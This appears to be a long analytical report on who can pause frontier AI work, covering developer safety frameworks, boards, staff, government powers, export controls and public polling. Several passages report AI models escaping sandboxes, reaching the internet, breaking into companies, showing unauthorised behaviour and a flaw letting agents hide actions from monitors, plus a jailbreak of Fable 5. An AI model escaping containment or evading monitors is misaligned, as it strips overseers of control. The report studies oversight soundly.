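Outsiders see less of the decision to use a model internally than of the developer's other decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also make this decision. If they conclude that a model in internal use poses far greater risks of sabotage or runaway AI research than any model the company has publicly analysed, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of reaching that conclusion, however long staff have been using the model. The 14-day wait that Anthropic announced in November restricts only internal use for research to make later models more capable.

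A developer has the best evidence about a model just before release, when its staff can test the version they plan to sell. In February 2025, shortly before the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing to release their own models, and he was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He ordered more tests. After almost a week the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which follows a Bloomberg account, reports that Amodei found the delay painful. If the tests had confirmed the team's fear, Anthropic's rules at the time would have required it to add protections, weaken the model or postpone the launch.

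At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different parts of the company recommends safeguards. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, senior management then decides, and can do so without the group's participation, so the group cannot block a launch by withholding its advice. At Google DeepMind, councils of senior staff review a safety case before the launch of any model that has reached one of the "critical capability levels" in the company's *Frontier Safety Framework*. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

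### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, for example by helping a novice produce a known pathogen. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases such a model. A Critical model could create new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

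OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced these levels in April 2025, along with a clause that allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to check that it would not add meaningfully to the overall risk. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk", but now might release a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

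The check on overall risk is easier to pass when rivals behave worse. If a careless company has already released a powerful hacking model, a second one of similar skill adds less danger than the first did. OpenAI could therefore relax its safeguards when the public already had the least protection.

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February, dropped that pledge and separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. The company said that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

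Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a significant lead, meaning clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model like its own. It will then hold back until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. A model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI's part in the research has roughly doubled the rate of progress and seems likely to speed it up further. In the policy's example of doubling, effective compute that normally grows ninefold in a year would instead grow 81-fold (9 × 9), which is two years' growth in one.

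These promises don't cover the most likely situation, in which several developers are close together and one of them is careless. Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a clear lead would be unusual, and one careless competitor is enough to cancel the other promise. Anthropic has promised no delay in that situation, though it may still choose to pause and says it would strongly consider doing so. It also decides whether a model is highly capable. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of its use of AI. That is close to the threshold, although METR measured only well-defined tasks.

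Anthropic made it harder to use its rivals' behaviour as a reason for going ahead. If that behaviour plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, adds that the reports let Anthropic signal that it considers the industry's risk unacceptably high even if it decides to proceed.

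In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind described some safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Developers have also rewritten their rules just as those rules were about to apply. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for AI research, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the policy that set the threshold. In May 2025, eight days before it first put one of its security standards into force, it removed sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard had to withstand. Anthropic gave reasons for both changes, arguing in 2025, for example, that few employees could steal a model and that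 the main danger came from large numbers of outside users. The reasons may be good, but the company can loosen a rule before it has to obey it, because its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose such changes and its board approves them after consulting the Trust.

California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for Californian and European rules, while calling its Preparedness Framework the foundation. Anthropic also has a second document, which Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode says is weaker than its main policy and contains nothing binding on internal use. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi, recounts this criticism and Amodei's reply, which listed decisions that had cost the company money, such as delaying its Mythos model and filtering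 biology questions aggressively. These examples are evidence that Anthropic is willing to lose money, but they do not answer Calvin's point about what a regulator could enforce.

### Boards and trusts

In November 2023 OpenAI's board had, on paper, about as much power to stop a frontier developer as any group of outsiders has had. It ran the nonprofit that controlled the company, it could dismiss the chief executive, and most of its members held no shares. On 17 November four of its six members dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. They said he had not been consistently candid with them but gave no example, so staff and investors had no specific reason to accept the loss of a successful leader. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it too, although he had voted for the dismissal. Many of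 the staff also stood to profit from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

People still disagree about whether this was a dispute about safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, concluded in 2024 that trust had broken down and that the directors had not acted out of concern for product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said that Altman had misinformed the board about the company's safety processes and that its members had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If she is right, the directors had authority and independence but lacked information, which Rosenbacke and colleagues list as one of the conditions for institutional control. The affair also showed that the board depended on the staff. Directors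 who want to hold back a model against the chief executive's wishes need the support of many employees, or at least a reason they can make public.

OpenAI's nonprofit kept control of the company when the business became a public benefit corporation, a decision that OpenAI attributed partly to talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. In October 2025 Delaware's attorney general announced a further condition that gives a safety committee of the nonprofit, a body outside management, explicit authority to require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the company's own thresholds would allow the release. Public accounts attribute the 2026 pauses to the company's management, not the committee.

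Anthropic's Trust has less direct power over particular models. It receives briefings on training and test results, can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. It can withhold approval if rivals are a major reason for going ahead. Otherwise its main power is to replace a majority of the directors, who could then overrule or dismiss the chief executive. Trustees who did this to stop a launch would risk losing staff, as OpenAI's board did in 2023. They would also face public shareholders and suppliers with contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

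### What developers held back in 2026

| Developer and dates | What it held back | Reason it gave | Reported cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models nearing release, for two weeks; its largest planned run, until 28 August | An unreleased model reached outside systems during cybersecurity tests | A quarter of production engineering projects on hold during the security work |
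| OpenAI, about 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal running of its frontier models, for 11 days | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error | A "real competitive cost", without a figure |
| OpenAI, from 28 September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, with no date for a return | Unauthorised behaviour, after researchers raised concerns | No figure |
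| Anthropic, November 2026 to January 2027 | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Security of the weights and better alignment, with no incident behind it | Six weeks in a race where rivals are months apart |

In August, OpenAI tightened its agents' network access and the sandboxes they work in, which are environments closed off from other systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). It also announced that it was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's account, *Path to Astra* (2026), gives the length of the two holds. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later disclosed the pause in engineering projects.

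Despite this work, a research model got onto the internet in September. OpenAI then paused training and set teams of agents to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and escaped, in some cases reaching the live internet. OpenAI found no easy way for agents to escape without its monitors detecting them. It repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use.

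KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI stopped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had voiced concerns, and that the company had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Zvi's *AI #195* records that OpenAI had launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 19 November, about seven weeks after the halt was announced.

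Anthropic's delay is the longest of the training pauses and the only one that did not follow a known fault. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) cites Amodei's explanation that the company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment work. He called six weeks "very substantial", given how close together the American developers are. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares kept rising after the morning's jump and closed 15.9 per cent higher.

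These delays are too short to detect from Epoch's index alone. At the trend of 14 points a year, even a complete six-week halt would set a developer back about 1.6 points, and an 11-day halt about 0.4, while Epoch's interval for the leading model in June was 6.5 points wide. The actual setback may have been even smaller, since a company that postpones pretraining can continue post-training, experiments and efficiency research. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic had continued to release advanced models after their chief executives called for a slower pace.

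### Employees as a check

Employees could halt the training of a frontier model by refusing to work on it, since few other people know how to do the work. In the largest known use of this power in the industry, OpenAI employees got their chief executive reinstated in 2023 by threatening to quit.

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) stresses that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. It helped make pacing a respectable subject in Washington. It was a weak check on management because managers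 were among the signatories and it made no demands of the companies.

When Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, he criticised the company directly. He had joined earlier in the year, partly because of its reputation for safety. He argued that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake, whereas Anthropic's staff understood this but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He thought accepting this race was a gamble that "should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (its messaging service), and that anyone planning to rush alignment would need to be extraordinarily confident that there was no better option. He called for agreements between laboratories and possibly a temporary ban on improving capabilities.

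Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its alignment work, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance of this happening within a decade above 10 per cent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and that the risk from present models was low. Some accounts have since treated him as having resigned too. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* described him as still working at Anthropic, and later coverage does not appear to contradict it.

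Coxon acknowledged that his departure would not slow the race by itself, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. The departure did draw attention. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public interest in AI risk, which grew further when the chief executives called for a slowdown. Amodei's first essay appeared four days after the resignation. Hardly anyone outside Anthropic can know whether Coxon hastened it, but it was probably already in preparation, since it included a three-step plan and a new commitment on outside evaluators. Coxon has since pledged to give away his equity, which makes it harder to attribute his warning to a financial motive.

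Earlier departures had at best a limited effect. In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, left after complaints that safety was losing out to new products. Altman and Brockman replied with a long statement that Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* described as vague. OpenAI disbanded the team Sutskever and Leike had led. People who resign also lose access to the evidence, so at the current rate of progress their warnings become outdated within months.

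Staff who stay may have more influence, at least if management listens. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers inside the company raised concerns, whereas no public resignation is known to have stopped a release. Anthropic's policy gives insiders some means of raising concerns. At least 200 employees must receive the full Risk Report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, to a board member if the complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep people quiet about safety. OpenAI made departing staff sign such agreements or risk losing equity they had already earned, until Vox exposed the practice in 2024.

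Staying at a developer also carries risk. In *AI #192*, Zvi points to the Wall Street Journal's coverage of OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers. A dismissal does not in itself prove retaliation, but it may make colleagues hesitate to object to a launch.

### Whether the pauses show responsibility at work

The case for the companies begins with what they have given up. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI twice stopped work on its most valuable models, and that its essay of 30 November said it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. OpenAI also described its failures in some detail, including how its agents had escaped during the repairs. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that responsible practices spread from one company to another because recruits and customers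 ask for them. If so, a visible delay at Anthropic could make it easier for someone at another laboratory to propose one.

Outsiders can check only part of this. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot earlier in 2026 and published their findings on 22 October. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), neither organisation had verified the fixes, and by then training had been running again for three weeks. The faults the review found are good evidence for letting outsiders in, but the reviewers had no say over the restart.

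Companies also decide whether to tell the public about an incident. Google announced in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal had asked about it. Anthropic disclosed break-ins at three organisations after reviewing 141,000 of its own test runs. The public cannot tell from announcements how many incidents, or how many decisions not to pause, companies have kept private.

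Anthropic's delay is harder to check than OpenAI's repairs because no incident prompted it. A training run can also start late because chips or data are not ready, and the two kinds of delay look alike from outside. Anthropic has been a listed company since November and could face shareholder lawsuits and the SEC if it gave a false reason for a material delay, so it is unlikely to have invented its reason. It could still have chosen to delay at a time when it had little to lose by waiting. Embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with access like an employee's, could look at the schedules and ask the engineers. METR had such access at Anthropic until October, though the company redacted much of what METR found most useful. Under its policy, Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year, which covers whether it followed its own procedures but not whether its judgements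 about risk were right.

Even perfect verification of a pause would not show who could have ordered it against the chief executive's wishes. Altman said in September that pacing would be "well worth this cost", and Amodei announced Anthropic's delay himself. Public accounts of the 2026 cases do not describe a board, trust or safety officer stopping a run or release that the chief executive wanted. The cases are good evidence that these chief executives will accept delays of days or weeks when they think them necessary, but almost no evidence of what would happen if one of them opposed a delay. Anthropic faces its next decision in January, when its minimum delay ends. Amodei has said that the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then, a judgment Anthropic will make itself.

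## How governments speed AI up and slow it down

Governments have more power over AI than their AI laws suggest. If Anthropic decides in January to start its next pretraining run, no American law will require it to wait. Yet in June, a single notice from the US Commerce Department led the company to withdraw its two best models from every customer the same day. So far, though, governments have mostly used their power to speed AI up.

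Governments took part in AI's development from early on. *How the State Built This AI Moment*, a 2023 New Atlantis article by Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm, disputed the common view that technology runs ahead while lawmakers struggle to catch up. It pointed out that since about 2017 governments had published AI strategies, paid for research, offered tax breaks and invited AI companies to help draft ethical guidelines. But public research money is now a small part of the total. The article's main American example was $140 million for seven research institutes, and four technology companies planned to spend about 5,000 times as much in 2026. Governments now affect the pace more through what they tax, buy, permit and forbid.

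### Taxes, contracts and permits

In July 2025 Congress again let companies deduct the whole cost of new equipment in the year they install it. Otherwise they would spread the deduction for servers over six tax years. On $1 billion of servers, either method saves $210 million in tax at the 21 per cent corporate rate, but immediate deduction saves all of it in the first year, while the slower schedule saves only $42 million that year. If a company's cost of capital is 8 per cent a year, getting the savings sooner is worth about $26 million, or 2.6 per cent of the servers' price. That is too small to be the reason anyone builds a data centre. The extra $168 million of cash in the first year probably matters more to companies that build from their own profits. Chip factories get a much larger benefit, a tax credit of 35 per cent of what they invest.

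Governments also buy AI, which lets them influence its direction. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic then refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk", a term normally reserved for foreign threats. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* reports that Anthropic filed two lawsuits alleging illegal retaliation. The contract was small compared with Anthropic's revenue, but other military suppliers may avoid a company with that label.

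Permits affect how soon companies can turn investment into computing capacity. An executive order of July 2025 told federal agencies to shorten environmental reviews for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts, and to offer federal land. It did little about zoning and grid connections, which states, towns and utilities largely control and where the public has expressed its opposition. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that after the November elections Trump urged communities to charge the companies rather than shut them out. He also said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. Such a ban might slow them down, since building abroad is one way to avoid the crowded American grid.

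### Pre-emption and the language of a race

The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strike a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, so the administration tried other routes to pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists them. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's where they conflict. Neither measure is a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can cancel a state law.

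Governments can also influence AI law through pressure that has no legal force. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to the majority leader opposing it. Fiefia plans to reintroduce it. The bill would hardly have delayed a training run, so blocking it did little to speed up AI this year. The larger effect of federal pre-emption is to protect developers from stricter laws that states might pass later.

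Supporters of a single federal rule also make an economic argument that doesn't depend on a race. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association of technology companies, warned in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) that differing state requirements would burden small businesses most. His association estimates that pre-empting state rules would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on the association's assumptions.

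Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. If AI is seen as a race in this way, an official who proposes a safety test must show that it is worth losing ground to China. Open Magazine observes that governments can demand accountability from AI companies while favouring faster development because they want their country to lead.

### The American position in 2026

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, recommended more than 90 federal actions, most of them meant to speed up building and adoption. It also assigned the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, to evaluate frontier models for national security threats. Developers cooperate through voluntary agreements. In June 2026 Trump ordered another voluntary program, in which the government would examine frontier models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White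 House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) suggests that he was reacting to the models' growing ability to carry out cyberattacks.

Amodei's call for pacing in September did not persuade Trump. He said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump ordered federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence".

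Each company promised internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess them, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the commitments into law over time. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord creates no government auditor and no common test method. The Accord also names no capability or test result that would require a company to stop. If the outside auditor finds a serious fault, the company's own board decides what to do. The Accord still improves on the frameworks that dealt mainly with release, because it also covers training.

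On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It also includes the heads of the FTC and the federal personnel office, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Its stated purpose is to keep America in the lead, and it has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. A month later the Justice Department set up its own task force. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists the department's targets as foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. Neither body has an announced power to delay a model.

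In the elections of 3 November, Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress, starting in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs promise to investigate AI companies and chip exports. It also describes a bill on frontier developers that its Democratic sponsor is rewriting so that it would not override stricter state laws. The president can still veto bills that Congress passes.

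### The June order against Anthropic

The United States does not require a licence to train or release a frontier model, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export law to much the same effect as a licensing requirement. It told Anthropic that Claude Fable 5, released that week, and the more restricted Mythos 5 were subject to export controls that barred access by foreign nationals inside or outside the country. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's country. Anthropic presumably had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

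Anthropic believed the government had learned of a method for getting round Fable 5's safeguards, but said it had received only verbal evidence. In The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*, the company, which is an interested party, says the method had turned up a few minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could also find. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the department lifted the order on 30 June after a review. The order lasted eighteen days, about as long as OpenAI's voluntary pauses, but it cut customers off from a product that was already on sale.

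The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it restricted internal use, which hardly any other rule does. A similar order covering an unfinished model could stop many of a developer's researchers from working on it, though Commerce has not tried this. Anthropic objected to the method but said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts. Congress has not created such a process, so companies cannot know in advance what would lead to an order or how to get one lifted.

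### Chips for China

Export controls on chips slow Chinese developers and may slightly speed up American ones, because when supply is short, chips that can't go to China are available to other buyers. The policy has been erratic. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, and that Nvidia later halted H200 shipments to China.

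In November Commerce restricted another route, by which Chinese companies that could not import the best chips could rent time on them in other countries. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know the data centre will give more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or in another country under an American arms embargo. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's rated speed. An H100 or H200 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 chips, which draw about one megawatt.

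At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 760 such chips would take about ten years to perform 10^26 operations, a common legal threshold for a frontier model. The rule should therefore prevent a Chinese developer from renting enough chips in one place for a large pretraining run. The limit applies to one data centre or to several linked ones, so a developer might still rent smaller amounts at many separate sites, which would be enough for many experiments and for serving customers.

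The rule may not survive in court. The Commerce Department had earlier advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and had asked Congress for the power to control it (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The rule also formally repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which was never enforced and would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. That was the only regulation written for model weights, and the department dropped it five months after using its general powers against two models.

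### The European Union and China

The European Union (EU) has the most complete AI law. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once training has used more than 10^25 operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that point or learning that it will. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to a model, ask the developer to restrict or recall it, and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. But the Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. The EU also wants to move faster, and in 2025 the Commission launched a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres.

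China supports AI heavily but requires some services to pass a review before release. A state semiconductor fund raised 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, in 2024, and an August 2025 plan calls for more than 70 per cent use of AI devices and agents by 2027. Under 2023 rules, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Officials have registered hundreds of services. The assessments focus on a model's output, particularly about politics, and the rules don't cover models that a company has not offered to the public. Chinese regulators can therefore keep a product off the market more easily than American regulators can, but the rules give them no similar check before training. The government can also put pressure on companies by influencing which chips they buy and which companies get state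 money.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. In September they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The channel should help if, for instance, an American company's AI agents break into Chinese infrastructure without orders and Beijing must decide whether this is an attack. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, asks in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether the two governments have defined an incident and who staffs the channel on each side. In mid-November it was still unclear whether the channel was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

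After Shenzhen, Trump said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", a change from his position in September, but he gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent had also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing models before release.

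None of this limits AI training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Trade disputes could also disrupt the talks. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new chip rule in the week of the summit. Shared test methods would still be useful, because neither government could verify a limit on AI capabilities if the two measured them differently.

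### Who can lawfully stop what

| Body | Training run | Internal use | Product on the market |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Commission | No, though it may receive notice during training | Not if use is purely internal | Yes: can seek restriction or recall, and fine a developer that refuses |
| US Commerce Department, through export controls | Untested; could bar foreign staff | Partly: the June order covered Anthropic's foreign employees | Yes in effect, as in June |
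| US Federal Trade Commission | Only if the company breaks consumer law, for example with unlawfully gathered data | Same condition | Same condition, by order or through a court |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No | No | No: tests by agreement |
| California | No | No, but receives summaries of risks from internal use | No; fines of up to $1 million for each violation |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | No | No | No; fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
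| Illinois | No known power | No known power | No known power; requires safety audits |

The laws in the three states mainly produce information. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical incidents, normally within 15 days. In October, its legislature added a process for validating AI auditors. New York's legislature originally passed a ban on releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but removed it in later amendments. The attorneys general of these states can ask a court to stop an unlawful business practice, but training a risky model is not in itself unlawful. Apart from the Commerce Department, whose route is untried, no body in the table could have stopped one of the 2026 training runs simply because it was dangerous.

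### Whether states bear the main responsibility

The argument that states are mainly responsible starts from the developers' complaint that each can slow only itself. An agreement among them would not solve this, because competitors who jointly restrict what they produce risk breaking antitrust law. Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to pace AI. A legislature could impose the same limit on every developer in its territory or permit them to agree on one, and governments can make treaties with each other. If a party that alone can prevent a serious harm has a duty to try, states have the main responsibility for AI's future pace. They also bear some responsibility for its present speed, because their tax breaks, contracts and permits helped to produce it.

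Governments depend on AI companies for growth, tax revenue and military advantage, and no American president wants the best models to come from China. This makes governments less likely to restrain the companies, but it does not remove the duty to do so. Governments also depend on banks and drug companies, and they still close banks and refuse to approve drugs.

The objection that governments know too little is stronger. Anthropic says the June order rested on a misunderstanding of what the model could do, and officials who misjudge a product will find it even harder to judge a training run before there is a model to test. But developers face the same difficulty, and a government can at least require them to keep records, report incidents and give independent evaluators access, even if it understands the models less well than they do. The EU can already require independent evaluation of models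 on its market.

No single state can bind every AI developer. The European Commission can remove a model from the EU market, but the developer can go on training it in Texas. The United States has more power, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI are all American, and one act of Congress could bind every leading developer outside China. Responsibility is therefore very uneven among states. A small country with no developers can do little beyond setting conditions for its own market and pressing larger countries to act. How much an American limit would achieve without China depends partly on how far behind Chinese developers are, which is disputed.

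There is some evidence of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Doezema and Frahm counted at least 26 members with ties to large technology companies on the EU's 52-member expert group on AI, and the H200 decision followed Huang's lobbying. But the November chip rule went against Nvidia's interests. According to the Commerce Department's press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement inside the government. An industry that has won over one department may still lose to another. The risk of capture is greater when a single office can act alone and without giving reasons, as Commerce did in June. A statute with published criteria and a right of appeal would make it harder for an industry or a president to sway decisions.

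## What the public wants and how far it reaches the decision

Most Americans want AI to advance more slowly, but their elected government mostly tries to speed it up. This disagreement is at least three years old, and AI has advanced faster in that time. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group, found that 72 per cent of American voters wanted to slow AI down and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*.

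### Do two thirds of Americans think AI is too fast?

Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, repeats a common claim that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. The claim most likely comes from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, run from 17 to 23 February 2026. Asked "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing...", 63 per cent chose "too quickly", 2 per cent "too slowly", 19 per cent "at about the right pace" and 16 per cent "not sure" (Pew Research Center, 2026). *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase "roughly two-thirds" in the heading above these figures. The margin of error is 1.6 points, so the true share is probably a little below two thirds.

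A later poll gave almost the same figure. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that the AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, after Amodei's call for pacing, and 64 per cent thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly. The two results are less similar when people without an opinion are left out. AP-NORC's figure barely changes, because few people in its poll gave no opinion, but Pew's rises to 75 per cent. In the AP-NORC poll, 8 per cent said "too slowly", four times Pew's share, perhaps because the question was about AI in the United States and made some people think of foreign rivals.

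YouGov (2026) and Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) report similar American polls. The research groups Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights commissioned a British survey for *UK Compass*, a report that argues for stronger regulation.

| Survey | When and whom | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew Research Center | February 2026, 5,119 US adults | 63% | 19% | 2% |
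| AP-NORC, in Labow | September 2026, 2,140 US adults | 64% | About a quarter | 8% |
| YouGov | 29 May to 1 June 2026, Americans | Democrats 71%, Republicans 66%, independents 59% | 22% | 1% |
| Fox News, on the *use* of AI | January 2026, 1,005 US registered voters | About 60% | About 30% | 6% |
| *UK Compass* | December 2025, 2,911 UK adults | 65% | Not reported | 2% |

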